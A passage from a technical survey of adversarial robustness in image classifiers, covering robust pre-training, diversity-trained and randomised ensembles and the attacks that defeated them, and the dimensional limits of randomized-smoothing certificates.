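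Freezing the pre-trained layers prevents this, but new layers on top can still be fragile. Chen and colleagues' best network kept 18.22% robust accuracy with ordinary tuning of only the new layers. Fan and colleagues tried to improve this result for the simplest form of tuning, which keeps the whole pre-trained network fixed and trains only one linear layer on the new labels.

AdvCL is based on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered versions, or views, of the same image and different features to other images. For two views with features z₁ and z₂, the loss is

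$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k)/t)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, t is a constant, and the sum covers all the other views in the batch. AdvCL uses four views of each image. Two are random crops, recolourings and similar alterations. One is the complete image with an adversarial perturbation chosen to make the loss as large as possible. The last contains only the image's fine detail, which Fan and colleagues call its high-frequency component. AdvCL also sorts the images into clusters with an existing network and adds adversarial training with the cluster numbers as labels, because features learned by contrast alone may not separate classes well.

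Perturbing the complete image made the greatest difference. Earlier methods had perturbed the cropped and recoloured versions, and switching raised accuracy under PGD from 43.51% to 50.19%. Adding the fine-detail view raised it to 50.45%.

With one ordinary linear layer on top, AdvCL kept 42.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 39.13% for the best earlier self-supervised method and 16.07% for Chen and colleagues' method. This is clear progress in pre-training without labels, but a network with labelled adversarial pre-training already kept 42.22% under the same conditions. AdvCL led that network by about six points under PGD (50.45% to 44.4%) but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent advantage came from the weaker attack.

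Robustness transferred less well to a new dataset. Fan and colleagues pre-trained AdvCL on CIFAR-10 and then tuned it on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 25.74% with an ordinary linear layer and 34.70% with adversarial tuning of the whole network. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had already studied how to carry robustness from one task to another.

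Adversarial pre-training can be worthwhile even when robustness isn't needed. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and standard ImageNet networks as starting points for 12 classification tasks, object detection and instance segmentation. The robust networks consistently matched or outperformed the standard ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. These results concern performance on the new tasks and don't show that the fine-tuned networks resist attacks.

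### What pre-training saves in computation

Chen and colleagues' pre-trained networks reached their best results after 45 to 60 epochs of adversarial tuning, compared with 99 for networks that started from random parameters. Ordinary and adversarial pre-training saved about the same number of epochs. The 45 to 60 epochs do not include pre-training.

The same omission affects a larger claim by Jeddi and colleagues, who report that their method cuts training time by up to a factor of ten. On CIFAR-100, their ten adversarial epochs took 486 minutes, compared with about 5,000 minutes for full adversarial training of the same architecture. But their method first needs a model with standard training, which took about 750 minutes. The total is about 1,240 minutes, roughly a quarter of the time for full adversarial training. Methods without pre-training can also be fast. One that reuses adversarial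 examples from earlier epochs reached 50.96% on CIFAR-10 in 134 minutes, close to the 51.7% that Jeddi and colleagues reached in 486 minutes.

Fine-tuning saves the most time when a suitable pre-trained network can be downloaded. On ImageNet, Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned a public ResNet-50 in 32 hours, compared with about 280 hours for adversarial training from scratch. At an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 2/255, the fine-tuned network had 43.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.0% for the network trained from scratch, and slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images. Starting from a public ResNet-50 pre-trained on about a billion images raised accuracy under attack to 50.5% for the same 32 hours of fine-tuning. Later researchers used a similar approach with CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions.

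Adversarial pre-training requires more computation. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes at least ten times as long as ordinary training, and their method applies it to all of downsampled ImageNet before the five short epochs on CIFAR. The extra computation is easiest to justify when many people use the resulting network.

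## Ensembles trained to disagree, 2019 to 2023

Suppose one classifier labels a point in the plane by the sign of its first coordinate, and another by the sign of its second. Both label the point (1, 1) positive, and an attacker must move it by 1 to make either wrong. If a defender averages the two scores, the answer stays positive as long as the coordinates add up to more than zero. The nearest error is then at the origin, so the ℓ2 distance to an error rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. The ℓ∞ distance is still 1, because that norm counts only the largest change to any coordinate, and the attacker can reach the origin by lowering both by 1.

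The gain comes from the two gradients being perpendicular. If M linear classifiers have perpendicular gradients of equal length and each fails at an ℓ2 change of r, their average fails at r√M. Networks are not linear, so the rule applies to them only roughly. In Cao and Gong's tests, an undefended CIFAR-10 network failed at a mean ℓ2 change of 0.11. By this rule, an ensemble would need about 21 such networks to reach the standard budget of 0.5.

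In ℓ∞, the angle between gradients does not determine whether an ensemble is more robust than its members. For example, the classifiers with scores (x₁ + x₂)/2 and (x₁ − x₂)/2 also have perpendicular gradients, and the point (2, 0) is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from an error for each of them. For their average, x₁/2, the distance is 2. An ensemble gains robustness in ℓ∞ when fooling its members requires opposite changes to the same pixel value, but not when the members depend on different pixels.

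He et al. (2017) found that combining weak defences did not stop adaptive attacks. Such attacks succeeded even against an ensemble of specialists, which were trained on different sets of classes so that they would disagree on adversarial examples. From 2019, several groups looked for better ways to make ensemble members disagree.

### Four ways to make the members differ

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) makes the members disagree about the wrong labels. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train all K members together to minimise

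$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\,H(\bar F)\;-\;\beta\log\det(M^{T}M)$$

Here F^k is the vector of class probabilities from member k, F̄ is the average over the members, y is the correct label and H is the entropy. Each column of M holds one member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scaled to length one. The determinant is 1 if these columns are perpendicular and 0 if any two are identical. Because M leaves out the correct label, the members can still agree on it.

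The diversity term depends only on the directions of the columns, so on its own it would let training push all the wrong-label probabilities towards zero. The entropy term prevents this. With three members, ten classes and α = 2, as in the main experiments, the optimum gives the correct label a probability of about 0.59, and each member divides the rest equally among three wrong labels of its own. A change to the input that pushes one member towards "cat" should then be less likely to push the others the same way.

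On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three small ResNet-20 networks kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Its accuracy on unaltered images was also slightly higher, and training took only about 10% longer. But the objective constrains the members' outputs only on the training images, so it does not directly control how those outputs change when someone alters an image.

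Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients themselves. They add a penalty to the average cross-entropy loss, with a weight of 0.5:

$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a,\nabla_x L_b)\big)$$

Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles with a penalty that smoothly approximates the largest cosine between any two members' loss gradients. The usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input. This leaves many zeros in the gradients, which blocks training through the penalty, so they used leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. They claimed robustness only to transfer attacks.

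This penalty has a geometric limit, because the largest pairwise cosine among M vectors cannot be lower than −1/(M − 1), which is −0.5 for three members and −0.25 for five. For a large ensemble, the best arrangement is therefore close to perpendicular. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that separately trained networks are likely to have roughly perpendicular gradients anyway. In a small ensemble, the risk is that strongly opposed gradients cancel. The averaged loss is then flat at the image, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even if there are errors nearby.

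Adam and Speciel proposed another measure, the share of all directions in which every member loses confidence in the correct label. A lower share is supposed to be better. It is one half for identical copies and about 1/2^M for M separately trained networks. They warn against treating it as a measure of robustness. Three copies of an adversarially trained network score worse than three separately trained undefended networks but may well resist attacks better. Ten classifiers that each return a different fixed label get a perfect score because their gradients are all zero.

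The measure also concerns attacks that fool every member, but an attacker only needs to make the average wrong. In the opening example, lowering the first coordinate to −1.1 does this while one classifier is still right. In small experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, ensembles with better scores tended to resist attacks better. But at larger budgets, PGD often succeeded whether or not the ensemble had gradient training.

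The other two designs gave the members different tasks or different arithmetic. Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami assigned each class a codeword of M zeros and ones in 2019, and trained member i to predict the i-th bit. If Z(x) holds the members' raw scores, σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1, and A_j is the codeword of class j, then the ensemble returns the class with the nearest codeword:

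$$f(x) = \arg\min_j \;\|\sigma(Z(x)) - A_j\|_2$$

When the bits are rounded to 0 or 1, a code in which any two codewords differ in at least d places can correct any number of wrong bits below d/2. This works well on a noisy channel, where errors are mostly accidental, but an attacker can look for a single change to the image that flips the bits separating two codewords.

EMPIR, which Sanchari Sen and colleagues published in 2020, takes a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. For CIFAR-10, one network has full precision, one stores its weights in 4 bits and its activations in 2, and one uses 2 bits for both.

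### What stronger attacks left

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences in 2020, including ADP, the error-correcting codes and EMPIR. For ADP they used the released networks and the original budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255. Each row of the table adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack on ADP | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps of ε/10 | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
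| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three attempts per image | 7 |
| Boundary attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Boundary attack repeated a few times | 0 |

ADP's evaluation was flawed because the attacks stopped before they converged. The largest drop in accuracy came from changing the step size, probably because the original steps were too small. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel value may begin up to ε on the wrong side of the original and have to move as far as 2ε, but ten steps of ε/10 cover only ε. This may also explain why, as Tramèr and colleagues noticed, a similar attack without the random start had done slightly more damage.

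PGD still failed on the last images after 250 steps. The boundary attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues had developed in 2019, starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then follows the border between right and wrong answers back towards the original. Pang and colleagues had used many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and shared its weakness here.

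Tramèr and colleagues also found it suspicious that ADP appeared to beat adversarial training, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8% at a budget of 0.02, but those figures come from different attacks. Under the same PGD attack, Pang and colleagues had reported 30.4% for ADP, 32.8% for adversarial training and 36.2% for the two combined. The combination may have a real advantage, but the evidence for it came from the same ten-step attacks.

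To compute the attack's loss, the implementation of the error-correcting codes defence passed each member's score through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. This chain is numerically very unstable, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it was distorting the gradients. The defence's results had already given a clear sign of a problem, because it kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, at which an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Verma and Swami had taken the shape of the curve of accuracy against attack budget as evidence against gradient masking.

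Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the extra logarithm and used a loss based on the gap between class scores, which reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts for each, and counted the attack as successful if any step produced an error. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

EMPIR tested its ensemble against standard gradient attacks, but not against one designed for it, and reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the result, with gradients that passed properly through the low-precision layers. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at the much smaller budget of 0.031. The team had intended this attack as a first try, knowing that its loss was a poor match for a majority vote because an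 attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks.

### Attackers without the parameters

A defence that fails against white-box attacks may still help when the attacker cannot see the parameters. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this with ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker trained another ensemble of five with the same architecture and data, then used attacks built against it on the defended ensemble. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.03, and the last column shows accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

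| Training of the target ensemble | Unaltered images | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 |
| Gradient diversity | 84.0 | 50.0 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 |

Gradient diversity clearly helped, but ensemble adversarial training, the 2017 method that trains on attacks from a fixed outside model, gave higher accuracy both under attack and on unaltered images. Adding gradient diversity to it raised accuracy under attack by 5.4 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.2 points. When the attack budget was tripled, accuracy with gradient diversity alone was 11.7%.

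An attacker who can query the defence can make better transfer attacks by submitting training images, recording the returned labels, and training a substitute network on them. *Beware the Black-Box* tested ADP and the codes against this kind of attacker. On CIFAR-10, ADP did slightly worse than an undefended network. The codes also did worse, except when the attacker had only 1% of the training data. On Fashion-MNIST, ADP made almost no difference and the codes gained about 7 points on average.

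Members trained on differently transformed images also share weaknesses. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied an ensemble built from 72 image transformations. For reversible transformations, such as rotations and shifts, about 60% of the PGD examples computed on one member also fooled another. Attacking a single member reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 33% on average. Members with irreversible transformations, such as compression and denoising, kept around 50% accuracy, and adding more of them did not help. The 50% may be an overestimate, because the team could not carry perturbations back through those transformations and tested them with transfer attacks.

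### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

If separately trained networks already have roughly perpendicular gradients, it is puzzling that attacks transfer between them so well. Zhuolin Yang and colleagues gave an explanation in 2021. A gradient describes the loss only very close to the image, and how far from the image it stays accurate depends on the model's smoothness.

A short calculation shows the role of smoothness. Suppose that the gradient of member G's loss changes by at most β for each unit of ℓ2 distance. Then for any change δ,

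$$L_G(x+\delta)-L_G(x)\;\le\;\nabla L_G(x)\cdot\delta+\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

If an attacker moves along another member's gradient and that gradient is perpendicular to G's, the first term on the right is zero, and the second term limits how much G's loss can increase. At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this limit is 0.125 for β = 1 and 12.5 for β = 100. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so with β = 1 this transfer attack cannot make G misclassify an image that it classifies confidently. With β = 100, the bound is too loose to rule out a successful attack, even though the gradients are perpendicular.

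Their method, Transferability Reduced Smooth training (TRS), accordingly penalises two things for each pair of members F and G:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla L_F,\nabla L_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(\|\nabla L_F(x+\delta)\|_2+\|\nabla L_G(x+\delta)\|_2\Big)$$

Because of the absolute value, training pushes the gradients to be perpendicular rather than opposed. The maximum picks out the steepest slope near the image, which training then flattens. Yang and colleagues reported that TRS did better than six earlier ensemble methods under eight white-box attacks. The smoothness term would make even a single network harder to fool, so this comparison alone can't show that diversity caused the gain. An attacker with full access can also move along the sum of two perpendicular gradients, which harms both members and leaves the defender with only the factor of √2 from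 the opening example.

DVERGE, which Huanrui Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids gradients as a measure of diversity and trains each member against the others' weaknesses. It takes two training images, x and x_s, and alters x_s within the budget until member j's internal features resemble those of x:

$$z_j = \arg\min_{\|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|f_j(z)-f_j(x)\|_2^2$$

To a person, z_j still looks like x_s, but member j processes it much like x. The other members then learn to give z_j the label of x_s. This is in effect ensemble adversarial training in which the members generate training attacks for each other and keep changing as they train. The team reported that their ensembles resisted transfer attacks better than earlier ones, and that adding members improved resistance further. Member j does not train on the examples made from its own features, so the method alone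 gives much less reason to expect white-box robustness. The team also combined it with adversarial training.

### Adversarial training of the whole ensemble

An ensemble uses more parameters and computation than a single member, so a fair comparison is with a single larger network. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) made this comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Strength in Numbers*. They treated the ensemble as one model, attacked its averaged prediction at every training step, and trained all the members on the resulting adversarial examples. The larger network was one and a half times as wide as a single member, which gave it roughly as many parameters as two members. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

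| Model | Unaltered images | After 500 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, ordinary training | 95 | 2 |
| One network, adversarial training | 84 | 44 |
| One wider network, adversarial training | 85 | 47 |
| Pair, separate adversarial training | – | 47 |
| Pair, joint adversarial training | 87 | 52 |

The jointly trained pair beat the wider network by five points under attack and two on unaltered images. Averaging two separately trained robust networks was no better than widening one, so the advantage came from the joint training. The pair with ordinary training kept 38% accuracy after 20 attack steps but fell to 2% with more steps, which again shows that a short attack can make an ensemble look robust.

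Joint training also made the members specialise, even without a diversity penalty. In an ensemble of four, the members' individual accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, while the ensemble's was 87.6%. Under the strongest attack, the best member's accuracy was 43.9% and the ensemble's was 49.7%. Averaging the raw class scores instead of the probabilities, which removes one possible source of masked gradients, gave 48.7%. Four members were no more robust than two under 20-step PGD, so the benefit of extra computation fell quickly. All these tests predate AutoAttack, and a better attack could change the small five-point advantage.

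Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues developed the joint approach further in 2022 with margin boosting. The margin is the score of the correct label minus that of a wrong label. They look for the mixture Q of classifiers h that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{(x,y),\;y'\ne y,\;\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[h_y(x+\delta)-h_{y'}(x+\delta)\big]$$

The attacker chooses the training example, the wrong label and the perturbation, and the defender chooses the mixture of classifiers. If the resulting combined margin is above zero, no permitted change to any training image can fool the averaged classifier. Because the objective is this combined margin, disagreement among the classifiers matters only where it raises the margin. Margins of this kind are also central to certified ensembles.

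With deep networks the solution is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues reported that their ensembles outperformed both earlier ensembles and single large networks. They also derived a loss function that also lowers the score of the wrong label under attack, and found that it improved ordinary adversarial training of single networks. Part of their ensembles' advantage over earlier work may therefore come from the loss rather than from having several members.

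### Choosing one member at random

Running every member of an ensemble on every input takes a lot of computation. A randomised ensemble draws one member for each query, so prediction takes no more computation than with a single network. Rafael Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that the randomness itself protects against attacks. If a defender uses a deterministic classifier, the attacker can fit every perturbation to it, and the defender would then do better with a classifier trained on those perturbations. The attacker can adapt to that one too, so neither side can settle on a fixed choice. Pinot and colleagues proved that, if the attacker incurs a penalty for altering inputs, then for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture that does better.

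One method trains a first network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples computed against the first, then picks between them with fixed probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's reported accuracy was 55% under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag replied in 2022 that this kind of attack gives a false sense of security. It follows gradients averaged over the members, and the opening example shows how that can fail. If the defender picks one of the two classifiers with equal probability and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, the attacker can fool either classifier but not both, so the true accuracy at this point is 50%. With the usual logistic loss, however, the averaged loss is highest when the attacker moves diagonally to about (0.15, 0.15), where both classifiers are still right. Even an attack that maximised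 the averaged loss perfectly would therefore give a measured accuracy of 100%.

The ARC attack takes the members of a randomised ensemble one at a time and moves the input towards each member's nearest decision boundary. It keeps a change only if the members fooled have a higher total probability of being selected than those fooled before. Under this attack, randomised ensembles were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

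A rough calculation shows how adding a member to an ensemble can lower its robust accuracy. Suppose the defender chooses with equal probability between an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy and a network that an attacker can always fool. On the 45% of images where the attacker can't fool the robust network, the ensemble is right half the time, which contributes 22.5 points. On the other 55%, it is right half the time only if no single change fools both networks, which contributes at most 27.5 points. The ensemble's accuracy is therefore between 22.5% and 50%. It would beat the robust network alone only if no single change could fool both networks on each of at least 82% of the images in that second group.

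Choosing a member at random can therefore help only if the members are robust and attacks rarely transfer between them. In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out conditions under which such ensembles are useful and proposed a boosting method, BARRE, to train them. They reported that ensembles trained with BARRE withstood strong ℓ∞ attacks.

In the same year, Lucas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that for any random classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier returns label 1, and consider the deterministic rule that returns 1 whenever h(x) is above a threshold s between 0 and 1. If the correct label is 1, the attacker pushes h down to its lowest reachable value m, and the random classifier errs with probability 1 − m. The deterministic rule errs for every threshold from m to 1, which is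 a fraction 1 − m of the possible thresholds. The argument for label 0 is similar. The random classifier's error under attack is therefore the average of the deterministic rule's errors over all thresholds, and at least one threshold must do as well as the average.

For a randomised ensemble, this rule is a weighted vote with a suitable threshold. The vote gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image in the hope of drawing a weak member. But it requires running every member instead of one chosen at random.

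## Limits on what smoothing can certify, 2020 to 2026

Cohen and colleagues certify robustness to changes measured in ℓ2, whereas most results for adversarial training and ensembles use an ℓ∞ budget. Changing all d pixel values by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. A certificate with ℓ2 radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d, but does not guarantee robustness at any larger ℓ∞ budget.

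| Dataset | Pixel values (d) | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | Usual ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 radius needed for that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

The radius of 6.09 needed for ImageNet is twice the largest in the main results of Cohen and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Two papers from 2020 show that no noise distribution can avoid the problem for ℓ∞ as images get larger.

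### Why a different noise distribution does not help

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) assume that the noise on each pixel value is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which is symmetric about zero and has variance σ². Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely labels under this noise, with p₁ at least one half.

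The proof considers the sum of the noise over all pixel values. Independent errors partly cancel, so this sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every pixel value by ε raises the sum by εd, which grows much faster with d. A base classifier that looks only at the sum is therefore easy to fool. Suppose that it returns the first label when the sum is at most s₁ above its value for the original image, and the second when it is at least s₂ above, with s₁ and s₂ chosen to give the probabilities p₁ and p₂. The smoothed label changes once εd exceeds (s₁ + s₂)/2. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, puts an upper bound on both thresholds, and the result is

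$$r_\infty \;\le\; \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right)$$

For an ℓp norm with p above 2, the factor is d^(1/2 − 1/p) instead of √d. In ℓ2 this factor is 1, so the bound does not shrink as the image grows.

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the bound is 2.24σ/√d, and Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ/√d. No other noise of this kind could therefore improve the radius by more than a factor of 1.75. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet at these probabilities would require a σ of at least 2.7, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The bound is loose when p₁ is close to 1, but Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper one for a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. Within that family, Gaussian noise is within a constant factor of the best possible.

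A different noise distribution could still help if the network classified images with that noise more reliably, which would raise p₁. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that, at a fixed σ, the shape of the distribution had almost no effect on the probability of the correct label.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption of independence and allows any noise distribution. It requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier whenever the top label leads by more than δ in probability. If some permitted shift changed the probability of a region by more than δ, the guarantee would fail for a base classifier built around that region. The noise distribution must therefore stay nearly the same under every permitted shift.

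This is possible only if the noise is spread widely enough. If the noise along the direction of a shift is usually much smaller than the shift itself, the original and shifted distributions hardly overlap. An ℓ∞ budget permits shifts of length ε√d, and Blum and colleagues find at least d/2 such directions at right angles to each other. The noise needs a mean square of order ε²d along each one. By Pythagoras' theorem these add up to order ε²d², or ε²d per pixel value. Removing the noisiest pixel value and repeating the argument extends the result to 99% of them:

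$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2] \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^2 d\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}$$

where c is a constant. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying in ℓ2 with Gaussian noise and dividing by √d is almost optimal for ℓ∞.

Their theorem is more general than Kumar's but weaker at realistic image sizes. For a lead of 0.8, the explicit constant in their bound on total noise means that certifying 4/255 on ImageNet requires a typical noise level of only about 0.12. Cohen and colleagues' classifier had 67% accuracy at twice that level. The theorem proves that the required noise grows without limit as images get larger, but it does not by itself rule out certifying the usual budget on ImageNet.

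### Using more information about the network

Both proofs concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier with the given label probabilities, and a real network may be much more robust than the worst such classifier. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) therefore attribute the limits to the certificates rather than to smoothing itself.

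Their main example uses uniform noise within a ball and a base classifier that returns the same label almost everywhere, so no attack can succeed. The certificate uses only the fact that the copies inside the ball received this label, so it has to allow for the opposite label everywhere outside. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a small shift moves most of the noise outside the original ball. The certified probability therefore falls towards zero as the dimension d grows, although the true probability stays at one. The example overstates the problem for Gaussian noise, where a label with probability one would have an unlimited certified radius.

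Ettedgui and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, the probability of the correct label rose when they made the noise ball slightly larger. They prove that the usual certificate is not the best possible for such an image, but the test does not measure how much larger the certified radius could be.

The proposed extra information is the label probabilities under several other noise distributions. The smoothed classifier keeps its original noise, so its accuracy doesn't change. Each additional measurement rules out some worst-case classifiers, and with enough measurements the certificate comes as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and measures the network on each, so the number of distributions it uses grows exponentially with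 the input dimension d. Two distributions are enough if the decision boundary is known to be a cone with its tip at a known point, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a deep network's boundary.

Ettedgui and colleagues did not implement the general method. Computing the certificate requires fitting one constant for each noise distribution, which they describe as a hard optimisation problem. Some of the quantities are also too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. For example, the volume of a ball in MNIST's 784 dimensions can be about e^(−1504).

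In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use one extra distribution and report consistently larger ℓ2 radii than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also prove that the radius can grow in proportion to √d under assumptions they call mild. That growth would cancel the division by √d in converting to ℓ∞ and leave a constant ℓ∞ radius. The assumptions must exclude the classifier that looks only at the sum of the pixel values, because its smoothed version fails under small ℓ∞ changes and more information can only reveal robustness that a network already has.

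Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to reduce the dimension instead. They split an image into two smaller ones with m and n pixel values and smooth each separately. They state that the upper bound on the ℓ2 radius then falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, compared with 1/√d for ordinary smoothing. A fall with d in ℓ2 can be reconciled with Kumar's result if σ has to shrink as the image grows, for example because the total length of the noise is limited. With two equal halves, the new expression is 2.83/√d, so the bound improves by a constant factor but still shrinks at the same rate.

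### Discarding unrealistic noisy copies

Many noisy copies look nothing like real images, so a defender might count only those that satisfy some rule. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examine when this leaves the certificate valid. Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten copies and one label gets 90% of the remaining votes. The probability that a noisy copy both passes the filter and gets this label is 9%. Cohen's theorem applies to this joint probability but not directly to the 90%, which is a ratio whose denominator, the share of copies that pass the filter, changes when an attacker moves the image.

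If the set of permitted copies is convex, the 90% share of retained votes can safely go into the usual formula. Limiting pixel values to between 0 and 1 gives a convex set, but keeping only confident predictions generally does not. In one example with a single input value and σ = 1, the filter keeps copies below −1, which get label 0, and above 1, which get label 1. At −0.1, label 0 has 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19, even though the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the denominator gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

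Khilji and colleagues found the same error in released code for AuditVotes, a defence that keeps only confident votes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the code's formula reported 60.07% of images as certified and correct. The valid calculation gave 32.02%, and ordinary smoothing without the filter gave 39.17%. In a set of 128 images, they found twelve cases where the label changed inside the claimed radius.

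For some filters, a bound on how widely the retained copies spread gives larger valid radii than the joint probabilities do. Khilji and colleagues tested one such filter on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set. At a radius of 0.2, the bound certified 892 images, the joint probabilities certified 725, and smoothing without a filter certified 948. At 0.5, the figures were 381, 0 and 529, respectively. So far, restricting the noise to feasible inputs has made certificates smaller, and it does not ease the dimension barrier.

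### Uneven accuracy across classes

The barrier leads defenders to use more noise, which does not affect all classes equally. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so if a class's region is small, most noisy copies of an image in it land outside, and neighbouring classes win the vote. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) illustrates how such a region shrinks as σ rises, until the smoothed classifier misclassifies every member of the class.

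*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) cites measurements of this effect in networks trained with noise. At σ = 0.12, accuracy on unaltered images was 67% for cats, the worst class, and 92% for the best class. With more noise, accuracy was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. Cats may be harder to classify, which could explain much of the gap at σ = 0.12, but not why it grew from 25 points to at least 46. Average certified accuracy does not show this difference, which matters most when errors on one class are especially serious.

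### Certificates on attacked images

An attacker may be able to go beyond the certified radius with changes that people still don't notice. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built the Shadow Attack to produce images that are misclassified and also receive a large certified radius. For each wrong label ȳ it looks for the change δ that maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[L(\theta, x+\delta+\eta, \bar y)\big]-\lambda_c C(\delta)-\lambda_{tv}TV(\delta)-\lambda_s D(\delta)$$

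The first term makes the network mislabel noisy copies of the altered image. C penalises overall colour changes, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changing the red, green and blue channels differently. The result tends to be a smooth lightening or darkening that is hard to notice despite its large ℓ2 length. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier did not abstain. The table compares the mean certified radii.

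| Dataset and σ | Natural images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attacked images had larger radii on average than natural images, but the last two rows show the opposite. On ImageNet they tried only ten target labels, so a full search might have found larger radii. Even there, the radii of natural and attacked images overlap, so a radius threshold would not separate them reliably. The attacked images have the wrong labels, but their certificates are correct, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because no small change to these images would alter those labels.

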